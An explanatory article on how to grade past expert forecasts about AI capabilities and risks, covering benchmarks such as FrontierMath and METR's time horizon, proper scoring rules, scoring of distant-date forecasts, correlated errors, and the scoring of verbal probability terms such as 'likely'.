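# Grading past expert claims about AI capabilities and risks

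## What does it mean to grade a past claim about AI?

Grading a past claim about artificial intelligence (AI) means taking a statement about what AI can do, will do or might cause, and judging from later evidence how well it held up. Weather services routinely do this with their forecasts, but the practice is still uncommon in AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) listed the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. To resolve a forecast is to decide afterwards what happened and whether the claim came true. Until many claims have been resolved, readers have little except reputation to help them distinguish careful forecasters from those who only sound confident.

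Much of the material a grader could use comes from a few regular publications. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments set up the series after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The *State of AI Report* (2026) reviews research and industry each year. It closes with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its writers grade them in the following edition.

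AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions each time. In 2023, 2,778 people replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the survey's leader calls the answers rough estimates and acknowledges that seemingly unimportant wording changes can shift them. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel every month that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a proven record on short-range questions. AI 2027, by contrast, is a scenario in which a small group of forecasters narrated the development of AI from 2025 through 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains that they included measurable predictions so that they could later compare the story with events.

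### Two measures: FrontierMath and the time horizon

Many claims about capabilities refer to one of two measures. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, maintained by the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and the fourth is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The AI model may reason at length and run code, and then must submit a short program that returns the answer. The score is the percentage of problems the model answers correctly, with no partial credit. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

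Anyone grading a 2025 claim about a FrontierMath score has to decide which version of the benchmark counts. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrections and 12 removals across all tiers, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose significantly on the new version.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out most of its more than one hundred tasks and records how long they need. It runs the AI system six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task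 length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives 80%. Bengio and colleagues put the best systems at just over two hours on the 50% version and about 25 minutes on the 80% version, so a claim about "the time horizon" that doesn't state a success rate is ambiguous by a factor of about five.

The number measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes much faster than the human. The tasks are also tidier than most office work, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the measure's main creators warned in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision. Since May 2026 METR has also said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so no dependable measure exists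 for settling claims about much longer horizons.

### Which claims can turn out false, and when

Claims differ in whether any evidence could count against them and in how long a grader must wait for that evidence. The examples below come from the producers already described, the scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), and a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which 293 people answered. The probability given below is the median expert answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

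| Kind of claim | Example | What would make it false | When a grader can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated event | A real-time generative video game becomes the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch (State of AI Report) | Another title leads | After one year |
| Benchmark threshold | An AI scores above 85% on FrontierMath before 2026 (Metaculus) | No AI passes 85% in time | 1 January 2026 |
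| Probability | 50% chance that by 2030 an AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success (Forecasting Research Institute) | No single outcome | End of 2030, and only together with other forecasts |
| Range | Training methods become 2 to 6 times more efficient each year (Bengio and colleagues) | A yearly gain outside the range | Every year, given an agreed measure |
| Conditional | If progress keeps its current rate, AI will complete multi-day software tasks by 2030 (Bengio and colleagues) | The rate holds and the ability does not arrive | 2030 |
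| Statement about the present | Reliable automation of long or complex tasks "remains infeasible" (Bengio and colleagues) | A system that could already do it | On the day of publication |
| Hedge | Progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate (Bengio and colleagues) | Nothing | Never |

Claims about dated events and thresholds are the easiest to grade, provided the event is defined as well as dated. One of the State of AI Report's open forecasts is just "AGI 2027". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, very roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. The forecast has a clear date but can't be graded as it stands, because experts define AGI in ways that can put its arrival decades apart.

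A claim that gives a wide range is rarely false, because very different outcomes fit within it. For example, a prediction that efficiency will improve between twofold and sixfold each year would be correct whether the total gain over four years was a factor of 16 or almost 1,300.

The conditional in the table has another weakness. Bengio and colleagues started from tasks of 30 minutes at 80% success and a doubling every seven months. From early 2026, that trend reaches a little over 50 hours, or several working days, by the start of 2030. Since the conclusion is close to arithmetic, a grader can really test only whether the trend continued. If the trend speeds up, the condition fails because the rate changed, but the predicted ability arrives early. A strict grader would then declare the claim void, while a lenient one would count it as correct. This could happen, since in May 2026 METR measured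 an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic, well ahead of the seven-month trend.

Other conditions depend on human choices. In November 2026 the AI 2027 forecasters predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. The forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so grading it will require deciding what counts as substantial.

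A statement about the present should be judged against the evidence available on its date, because later progress cannot refute it. Bengio and colleagues supported their judgement on long tasks by citing the 50% horizon of just over two hours. That figure was already out of date when their report came out in February 2026, because METR had put one model, Claude Opus 4.5, at around four hours by 22 January. The judgement itself may well have been right, since most people would not call success half the time reliable.

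A hedged claim that AI progress could slow, hold steady or accelerate is true whatever happens. It may still be an honest description of expert disagreement. A reader can fairly ask whether all three outcomes deserved equal mention, but that question is about the claim's usefulness, not its truth.

### From claim to verdict

Resolution criteria are rules, written in advance, that state what evidence would make a claim count as true or false. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on a site where people bet with play money, uses the highest accuracy on record as of 31 December 2026. If Epoch AI updates the problem set and the new one is of comparable difficulty, the question switches to the new set. Epoch AI did issue an update, and the scores went up, so people may still disagree about whether the difficulty is comparable, but they would have had much more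 to argue about without the clause.

Graders have to improvise when a claim comes without criteria. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, would continue to dominate discussion without major alternatives. A year later the report gave its own prediction a partial mark and admitted that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". No instrument measures AGI, so the Forecasting Research Institute wrote a definition and asked its panelists whether more than half of them would one day agree that such a system exists. A vote can settle that question, but the forecast is then about the panel's future opinion and only indirectly about machines.

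The basic idea in grading probabilities is calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so no outcome would make the 50% forecast in the table false.

A grader also needs a baseline, which is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", that a forecaster should beat. When Epoch AI checked a set of forecasts for 2025, it printed the score at the time of the forecast next to the prediction and the result, so readers could see how much had changed. The choice of rule can change the verdict. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. That forecast is bold compared with "no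 change", but it adds almost nothing to "the trend continues", because 1.5 hours with a doubling every seven months also comes to about 3.4 hours by 31 December.

Graders are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Someone who reads an old forecast today already knows which of the worries in it later made the news, and must make an effort to remember how uncertain the outcome seemed at the time.

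### Three questions that a single grade can hide

A grade such as "hit" or "miss" shows whether a claim came true. People tend to read it as also showing whether the claim was reasonable when its author made it and whether that author deserves trust next time.

Even whether a claim came true can depend on the test used to measure it. The Metaculus question about a score of 85% on FrontierMath resolved No. One reason users gave against a Yes was an error rate of "probably 10%" in the problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. If a fatal error usually means that the official answer was wrong, even a flawless mathematician would have scored below 85%. The No stands, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Errors in the test may also partly explain Epoch AI's judgement of October 2025, which its *AI in math* lists under the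 title "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models".

Whether a claim was reasonable is a separate question from whether it came true. Suppose that AI systems passed eight of the last ten comparable benchmark thresholds within a year. One analyst looks this up and gives an 80% chance that the next threshold will be passed within a year. Another gives it 10% because she dislikes the company that built the leading model. No system passes the threshold in that time. The second analyst now looks wise and the first looks foolish, but if 80% was the true chance, the threshold would go unpassed one time in five.

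Real cases are harder to grade. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This did not happen within the year, and the report recorded a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report accepts the miss because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The prediction still looks perceptive, but readers who know about the export controls will find it hard to judge how perceptive it was in 2018.

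Readers need a longer record before they can trust an analyst. Over ten independent questions like the invented one, the second analyst would have the better score less than one time in a hundred. But forecasts about AI are rarely independent. A single year of fast progress in coding systems shifts the answers to every question about the time horizon in the same direction, so ten correct answers may be little more evidence of skill than one.

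To decide whom to trust, a grader also has to know who made the claim. The *International AI Safety Report* carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or any individual writer, and some of its forecasts come from other people. For instance, it gives a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, an estimate from experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute. If that forecast does badly, the poor grade belongs first to those experts, though Bengio and colleagues are responsible for having chosen it.

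## How are forecasts with numbers scored?

A single outcome can't make a 30% forecast true or false, so graders use a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. Three of these formulas are enough for most numerical forecasts about AI. The Brier score and the log score apply to yes-or-no questions, and the quantile loss applies to quantities such as a benchmark result or an arrival date. Lower numbers are better in the versions below, but some publications reverse the sign, so readers may want to check which version each source uses before comparing scores.

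### The three formulas

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the oldest of them in 1950:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability that the event will happen, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a fully confident mistake scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

The log score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

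Log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm. A forecast of 50% gets a log score of 0.69 whether or not the event happens. The Brier and log scores differ most for extreme probabilities. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who said 0% would get an infinite log score. As *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) points out, the log score is much harsher on overconfidence than on underconfidence. That makes it useful for rare disasters, where the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand matters a lot.

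The log score's harsh penalty for confident wrong forecasts causes problems when graders make mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if some questions have the wrong official answer, a forecaster can get a better log score by staying away from 0% and 100% than by stating the true probability.

For a quantity, forecasters often give quantiles. A 90% quantile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The quantile loss, also known as pinball loss, goes back to work by Koenker and Bassett in 1978, according to *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021):

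Quantile loss = τ(y − x) if y is at least x, (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x

In this formula, τ (tau) is the probability level, x is the forecaster's value at that level, and y is the value that occurred. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a milestone will arrive by 2030, so τ is 0.9 and x is 2030. If it arrives in 2033, the loss is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If it arrives in 2027, the loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which is smaller because the forecaster thought an arrival by 2030 was much more likely than a later one. For a median, τ is 0.5 and the loss is half the distance between x and y, whether the milestone arrives early or late.

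### Why an honest probability gives the best expected score

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by stating something other than what they believe. With the Brier score, a few lines of algebra show this. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, she expects a Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. She can't change the first term, which reflects the uncertainty of the event itself. The second term is smallest when p equals q. If she believes 30%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she says 30%, 0.25 if she says 10% and 0.30 if she says 0%.

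The expected penalty under the log score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which also has its only minimum at p = q. Moving the 90% quantile one year later adds 0.1 to the quantile loss if the event comes before that date and removes 0.9 if it comes after. These effects balance when the event is nine times as likely to come before that date as after it, which is what a 90% quantile means.

Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If a grader used the plain distance between p and y, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 from honestly reporting 30% and 0.30 from reporting 0%, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is also a poor rule, because it gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%.

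### A worked example: gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The original question asked for a year, but it can easily be treated as a yes-or-no question about 2025. The table also gives the scores each group would have received if AI had not reached gold-medal level by then.

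| | Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Brier score without a gold | Log score without a gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Someone who says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. However, an event with a true chance of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 tries.

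The comparison between the groups is also weaker than it looks. The experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Without a gold, they should have favoured the superforecasters by only 1.07 to 1. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, one of two AI researchers who bet on an Olympiad gold suggested a similar update in advance. His opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, would get twice his weight if the gold came, and he would get 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if it didn't. He added that a small update would also be reasonable, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

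If 8.6% were exactly right for a series of independent questions like this one, it would take nearly sixty of them, on average, for the evidence to favour the experts by 20 to 1. Detecting smaller differences takes far more questions. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues built a set of 1,417 questions that can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score between AI forecasters.

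### Calibration tables

With many forecasts, a grader can check calibration directly by grouping those with similar probabilities and counting how many events in each group happened. Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% |

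This forecaster's low and middle probabilities look too low, but the evidence is modest. If the forty events in the top row were independent and each had a 10% chance, eight or more would still happen about 4% of the time.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five favourites wins, a rate of 20% rather than the stated 10%, so the observer looks badly calibrated. The informed forecast still gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.85 compared with 0.99 for the uniform forecast when added up over all 100 cardinals.

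The Brier score can do this because it measures more than calibration. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe how to split an average score into three parts:

Score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Discrimination is how well the forecaster separated events that were likely from events that weren't. Uncertainty is the difficulty of the questions. In the invented record, half the events happened, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Miscalibration is 0.008 and discrimination is 0.072, so the average Brier score is 0.008 − 0.072 + 0.25 = 0.186. The poor calibration in the table therefore worsened this forecaster's score by only 0.008.

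### Baselines and the difficulty of questions

Whether 0.186 is a good score depends on what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. A skill score expresses the comparison as a fraction:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

This form works for scores like the Brier score, where a perfect forecast gets 0. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the baseline, and a negative value is worse than the baseline. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25 on the invented record, so the forecaster's skill is 0.26. The idea is old in economics. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, argued that comparing forecasts with simple extrapolation is more realistic than comparing them with zero error, which no forecaster can reach.

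Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are based on a proper score. A forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting a probability that differs from what they believe, although for the Brier score the gain becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. It is therefore safer to tell forecasters that they will be graded on the plain score and to calculate skill afterwards.

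How skilled a forecast looks can depend on the baseline. Critics described Metaculus forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI as close to chance. Metaculus replied that the claim relied on a small subset of questions or on treating a Brier score of 0.207 as a coin flip, and that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Against a coin flip, a score of 0.207 is a skill of 17%. But if only 30% of the questions had resolved Yes, someone who knew that share and answered 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and 0.207 would show almost no skill. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing the share of questions that resolved Yes.

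Raw Brier scores on easy and hard questions can't be compared. A forecaster who knows only how often such events happen (the true base rate, b) expects a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0099 for an event with a 1% chance. An analyst who forecasts only unlikely AI disasters will therefore have a much better average than one who forecasts close races between AI companies, even if neither has any special insight.

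Averaging over a mixture of questions doesn't solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but guesses on the rest scores about 0.125. Another has no insight into the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions. The second forecaster scores about 0.10 and ranks higher, even though the first would be more useful to someone worried about rare disasters.

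The simple remedy is to compare forecasters only on questions that all of them answered. Metaculus did this when it compared AI systems with professional forecasters. A third of the AI systems' questions also appeared in the professionals' tournament, and Metaculus hid the professionals' answers so that the AI systems couldn't copy them.

### What can be scored when the date is 2040?

Many forecasts about AI are dates. A forecaster whose median date for a milestone is 2040 gives it a 50% chance of arriving by then. Nobody can score that forecast in 2026, and even in 2040 the Brier score won't distinguish a good forecast from a bad one. A 50% forecast gets 0.25 whether or not the milestone has arrived. The quantile loss measures how far off the date was, but it can't be calculated until the milestone arrives, which could take decades.

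Graders can score more if the forecaster gives more than the median. Suppose that at the start of 2024, Anna and Ben both made forecasts for the same milestone.

| Probability that the milestone arrives by the end of | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 12% | 20% | 50% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 50% |

If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, a grader can already score the three elapsed years. Anna's Brier scores for those years add up to 0.057 and Ben's to 0.0005. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) gives the formal justification for scoring them this way. While an event is still pending, the ordinary Brier score works for dates that have passed but gives no information about later ones.

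The log score needs a small change for pending milestones. Until the milestone arrives, the penalty is −ln(1 − F), where F is the probability the forecaster gave to it arriving by now. Once it arrives, the penalty is −ln(f), where f is the probability she gave to the year it arrived. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) proves that a version of this rule is strictly proper, meaning that only the honest forecast gets the best expected score. Other adaptations need care, because *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) shows that several popular ones are not proper in general.

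Early scores for forecasts about distant dates provide some evidence, but it is weak. At the end of 2026, Anna's log penalty is 0.22 and Ben's is 0.02, which favours Ben by only about 1.2 to 1. If the milestone then arrived in 2027, and Anna had given that year 5% and Ben 1%, their penalties would be 3.0 and 4.6, and Anna would be ahead.

Surveys often collect several points on each respondent's probability curve, which a grader needs, but the published results mainly give the 50% year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked each respondent for three points. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the probability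 that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. The early points come due in 2028 and 2033, long before the 50% dates. Graders have to keep the two groups separate because the wording alone moved the 50% date by twenty years. Adamczewski recommends that summaries give at least two points on the curve, not just the 50% year.

Forecasts of nearer milestones are the other source of early evidence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on the first AI Impacts survey, noted that respondents expected many milestones within a decade, so the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. Both ideas assume that people who forecast near events well also forecast distant ones well. The Forecasting Research Institute expects its next batch of questions,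 which resolves in 2030, to provide evidence on how accuracy over two or three years relates to accuracy over five to eight.

### Why resolved questions favour early events

Scoring only the resolved questions and ignoring the pending ones distorts a forecaster's record. Suppose that at the start of 2024 a forecaster gives each of 1,000 independent events a 20% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over the period, and that she is exactly right. By the end of 2026, about 60 of the events have happened and those questions have resolved Yes, but none has resolved No, because that can't happen until the deadline. If a grader scores only the resolved questions, she will appear to have given a 20% chance to events that always happen.

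*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrated the effect by simulating a forecaster who knew the true probability of each of 100,000 events. Her forecasts looked too low at every check before the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 had deadlines after he collected the data, but including them raised the frequency of events relative to the forecasts by about 1.5 percentage points.

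The Olympiad question has the same weakness, because forecasters had to predict the year an AI would reach gold. If none had done so by 2025, the question would presumably still be open and missing from any count of resolved forecasts. Anyone who adds it to a tally of AI surprises should also look for milestones that forecasters expected by now but that haven't been reached.

Lehmann recommends including only questions whose deadlines have passed, whatever the outcome. He thinks it is even better to collect a probability for each year from the start. In the example with 1,000 events, the forecaster gave each event a 6% chance of happening by the end of 2026, and 6% of them did. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) also warns against sorting questions by how long the event took to happen, because the quick group will be full of events that happened sooner than expected. To compare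 short-range with long-range forecasts, a grader should sort them by the deadline set in advance.

### One cause, many misses

Scores are easy to misread when a single development decides many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten benchmarks a 20% chance of passing some threshold this year, and all ten pass. If the results were independent, this would happen about once in ten million years, and the forecasts would look badly wrong. But if all ten results depend on one new training method that has a 20% chance of working, all ten pass together one year in five, and each forecast of 20% was correct. The same forecasts get an average Brier score of 0.64 in a year when the method works and 0.04 in any other year.

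A standard approximation shows how much information such a record contains. If n forecast errors have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 2.0. Adding more benchmarks from the same year is therefore almost useless once the grader has a few.

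In the 2022 tournament, the Olympiad was one of four AI questions on which both groups underestimated progress. On each, the experts gave the actual result about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this treats the questions as independent. If the four results had one common cause, such as unexpectedly fast progress in language models, the evidence could be little stronger than that from a single question.

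Correlation between questions also affects who ranks first. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts maximise a forecaster's expected score, but not their chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he chose his answers to maximise his chance of coming first. They describe how a forecaster could assume one outcome of an uncertain election and answer every related question accordingly. Someone forecasting AI progress could do the same by assuming very fast or very slow progress throughout. Among many contestants, someone will have made the bet that pays off, and their top score will probably overstate their skill.

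Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts made at the start of each. Scoring one set of forecasts at several later dates isn't enough, because a single wrong assumption about the speed of AI progress could affect every forecast in the set.

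## How can words such as "likely" be scored?

The Brier and log scores require a number, but many statements about AI give only a verbal probability, such as "likely" or "plausible". A grader must decide what the word means before scoring the statement, and people disagree about that more than most writers expect.

The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent found that people can agree on a phrase while meaning different odds by it. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that in 1951 he and his colleagues on a review board warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent had meant about 65%, while the official had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked the other board members, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If no attack came, the Brier score for the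 warning could be anything from 0.04 to 0.64, depending on whose meaning the grader used.

Some words are easier to score than others because people agree more on what they mean. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials to put numbers on 41 expressions. He counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people chose a figure within ten points of the most common answer. "Likely" met that threshold, with 83% of the analysts choosing a figure within ten points of 70%. "Serious possibility", at 49%, and "could", at 60%, did not.

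Even "likely" can mean different things in different professions. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to people who work with that danger. Writers on AI disasters may use the word in the same way.

### The IPCC's two scales

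The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines its words in advance. This is its likelihood scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% |
| Very likely | Above 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% |

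Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers absorb these definitions. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences, most of them quoted from the IPCC's 2007 report, and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group could open the table at any time and another never saw it. Only 16% of the readers with the table gave a range for "likely" that lay entirely above 66%, compared with 8% of those without it. For "very likely" the figures were 6% and 3%. This test is strict, because a reader who answered "60% to 90%" for "likely" would fail it. But the best estimates were also too close to 50%, and *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes a later study that found the same tendency across 24 countries.

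A grader therefore has to choose between what the authors meant and what their readers understood. A published scale shows only what the authors meant, and only if it is their own scale, because institutions define the same word differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% for NATO.

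The IPCC's second scale measures confidence, in five levels from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. The two scales often appear together. In its 2013 report, the IPCC had high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely cause 1.5°C to 4.5°C of warming. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, quotes the IPCC's instruction to authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". For example, most people would give a coin toss a 50% chance of landing heads and have very high confidence in that figure.

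This makes confidence hard to score. The scale doesn't specify what share of medium-confidence findings should turn out to be true, so no share can contradict it. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* treats medium confidence as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", but a grader who did this would be scoring a forecast that the authors who assigned the label had declined to make. A grader can still check whether high-confidence findings fail less often than low-confidence ones. If they didn't, the labels would be useless as a guide to which findings to trust.

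The likelihood scale has its own complications. Dethier describes how the IPCC estimated the warming that people had caused by 2010–2019. Three studies gave 90% ranges that together ran from 0.89°C to 1.30°C. The IPCC chose a range that covered all three, 0.8°C to 1.3°C, and called it "likely", which means only that the probability is at least 66%. If such ranges prove right nine times out of ten, the IPCC worded them cautiously rather than estimating badly. Governments also influence the wording. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's methods, describes how delegates approve the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence and sometimes argue over a single term.

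### Scoring against the author's own scale

If a report defines its terms, a grader can test the definitions directly:

1. Collect every statement that uses the term, including the dull ones.
2. Decide which statements came true.
3. Compare the share that came true with the range in the author's table.
4. Calculate how often luck alone would produce a result at least that bad.

Graders need a rule for double hedges before they start scoring. Kent points out that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" would literally mean 56%. Writers almost never intend that, so he advises counting only "likely".

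Suppose a report on AI adopts the IPCC's scale and calls 20 developments "likely", and 12 of them happen. That is 60%, which is below the promised 66%. If each development had exactly a 66% chance and they were independent, the probability that k of them would happen is

C(20, k) × 0.66^k × 0.34^(20−k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 20. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 12 gives 0.36. An author who used the word correctly would therefore do this badly, or worse, more than a third of the time. Only nine or fewer successes would have a probability below 5%.

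The same 60% success rate becomes more telling as the number of statements grows.

| "Likely" statements | Came true | Chance of a result this low if each had a 66% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36% |
| 50 | 30 | 23% |
| 100 | 60 | 12% |
| 200 | 120 | 4% |

It takes about 190 statements to bring the chance below 5%. A less careful author is easier to detect. If the "likely" developments really had a 50% chance of happening, a grader with 20 statements and a 5% threshold would detect this 41% of the time, and one with a little over 60 statements would detect it about 80% of the time.

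These figures assume that outcomes are independent. If the average correlation between outcomes is even 0.1, 200 statements give about as much information as ten independent ones, so judging a report's use of "likely" fairly will usually take several editions.

A range also makes it hard to give a single score. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* proves that no strictly proper score for forecasts stated as ranges can be a single number. To compute a Brier score, a grader must pick a point within the range, and the choice can change the verdict. At 66%, the 20 statements get an average score of 0.244, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. At 83%, the midpoint between 66% and 100%, they get 0.293, clearly worse than 0.25. An author who meant 83% each time would have about a 1% chance of 12 or fewer successes. It is best to report the results for both readings.

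The test can also show that authors were too confident, but not that they were too cautious, because the record would still fit "above 66%" even if all 20 developments happened.

### Asking independent readers what the text implies

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, developed a method for documents that don't define their terms. It has four steps:

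1. List every unconditional forecast in the document, keeping close to the original wording.
2. Give the document and the list to several readers. They write down the probability that the text conveys, ignoring their own opinions, and the grader averages their answers.
3. Ask other people, who haven't seen the document, to research whether each event happened.
4. Score the averages as if the authors had stated them.

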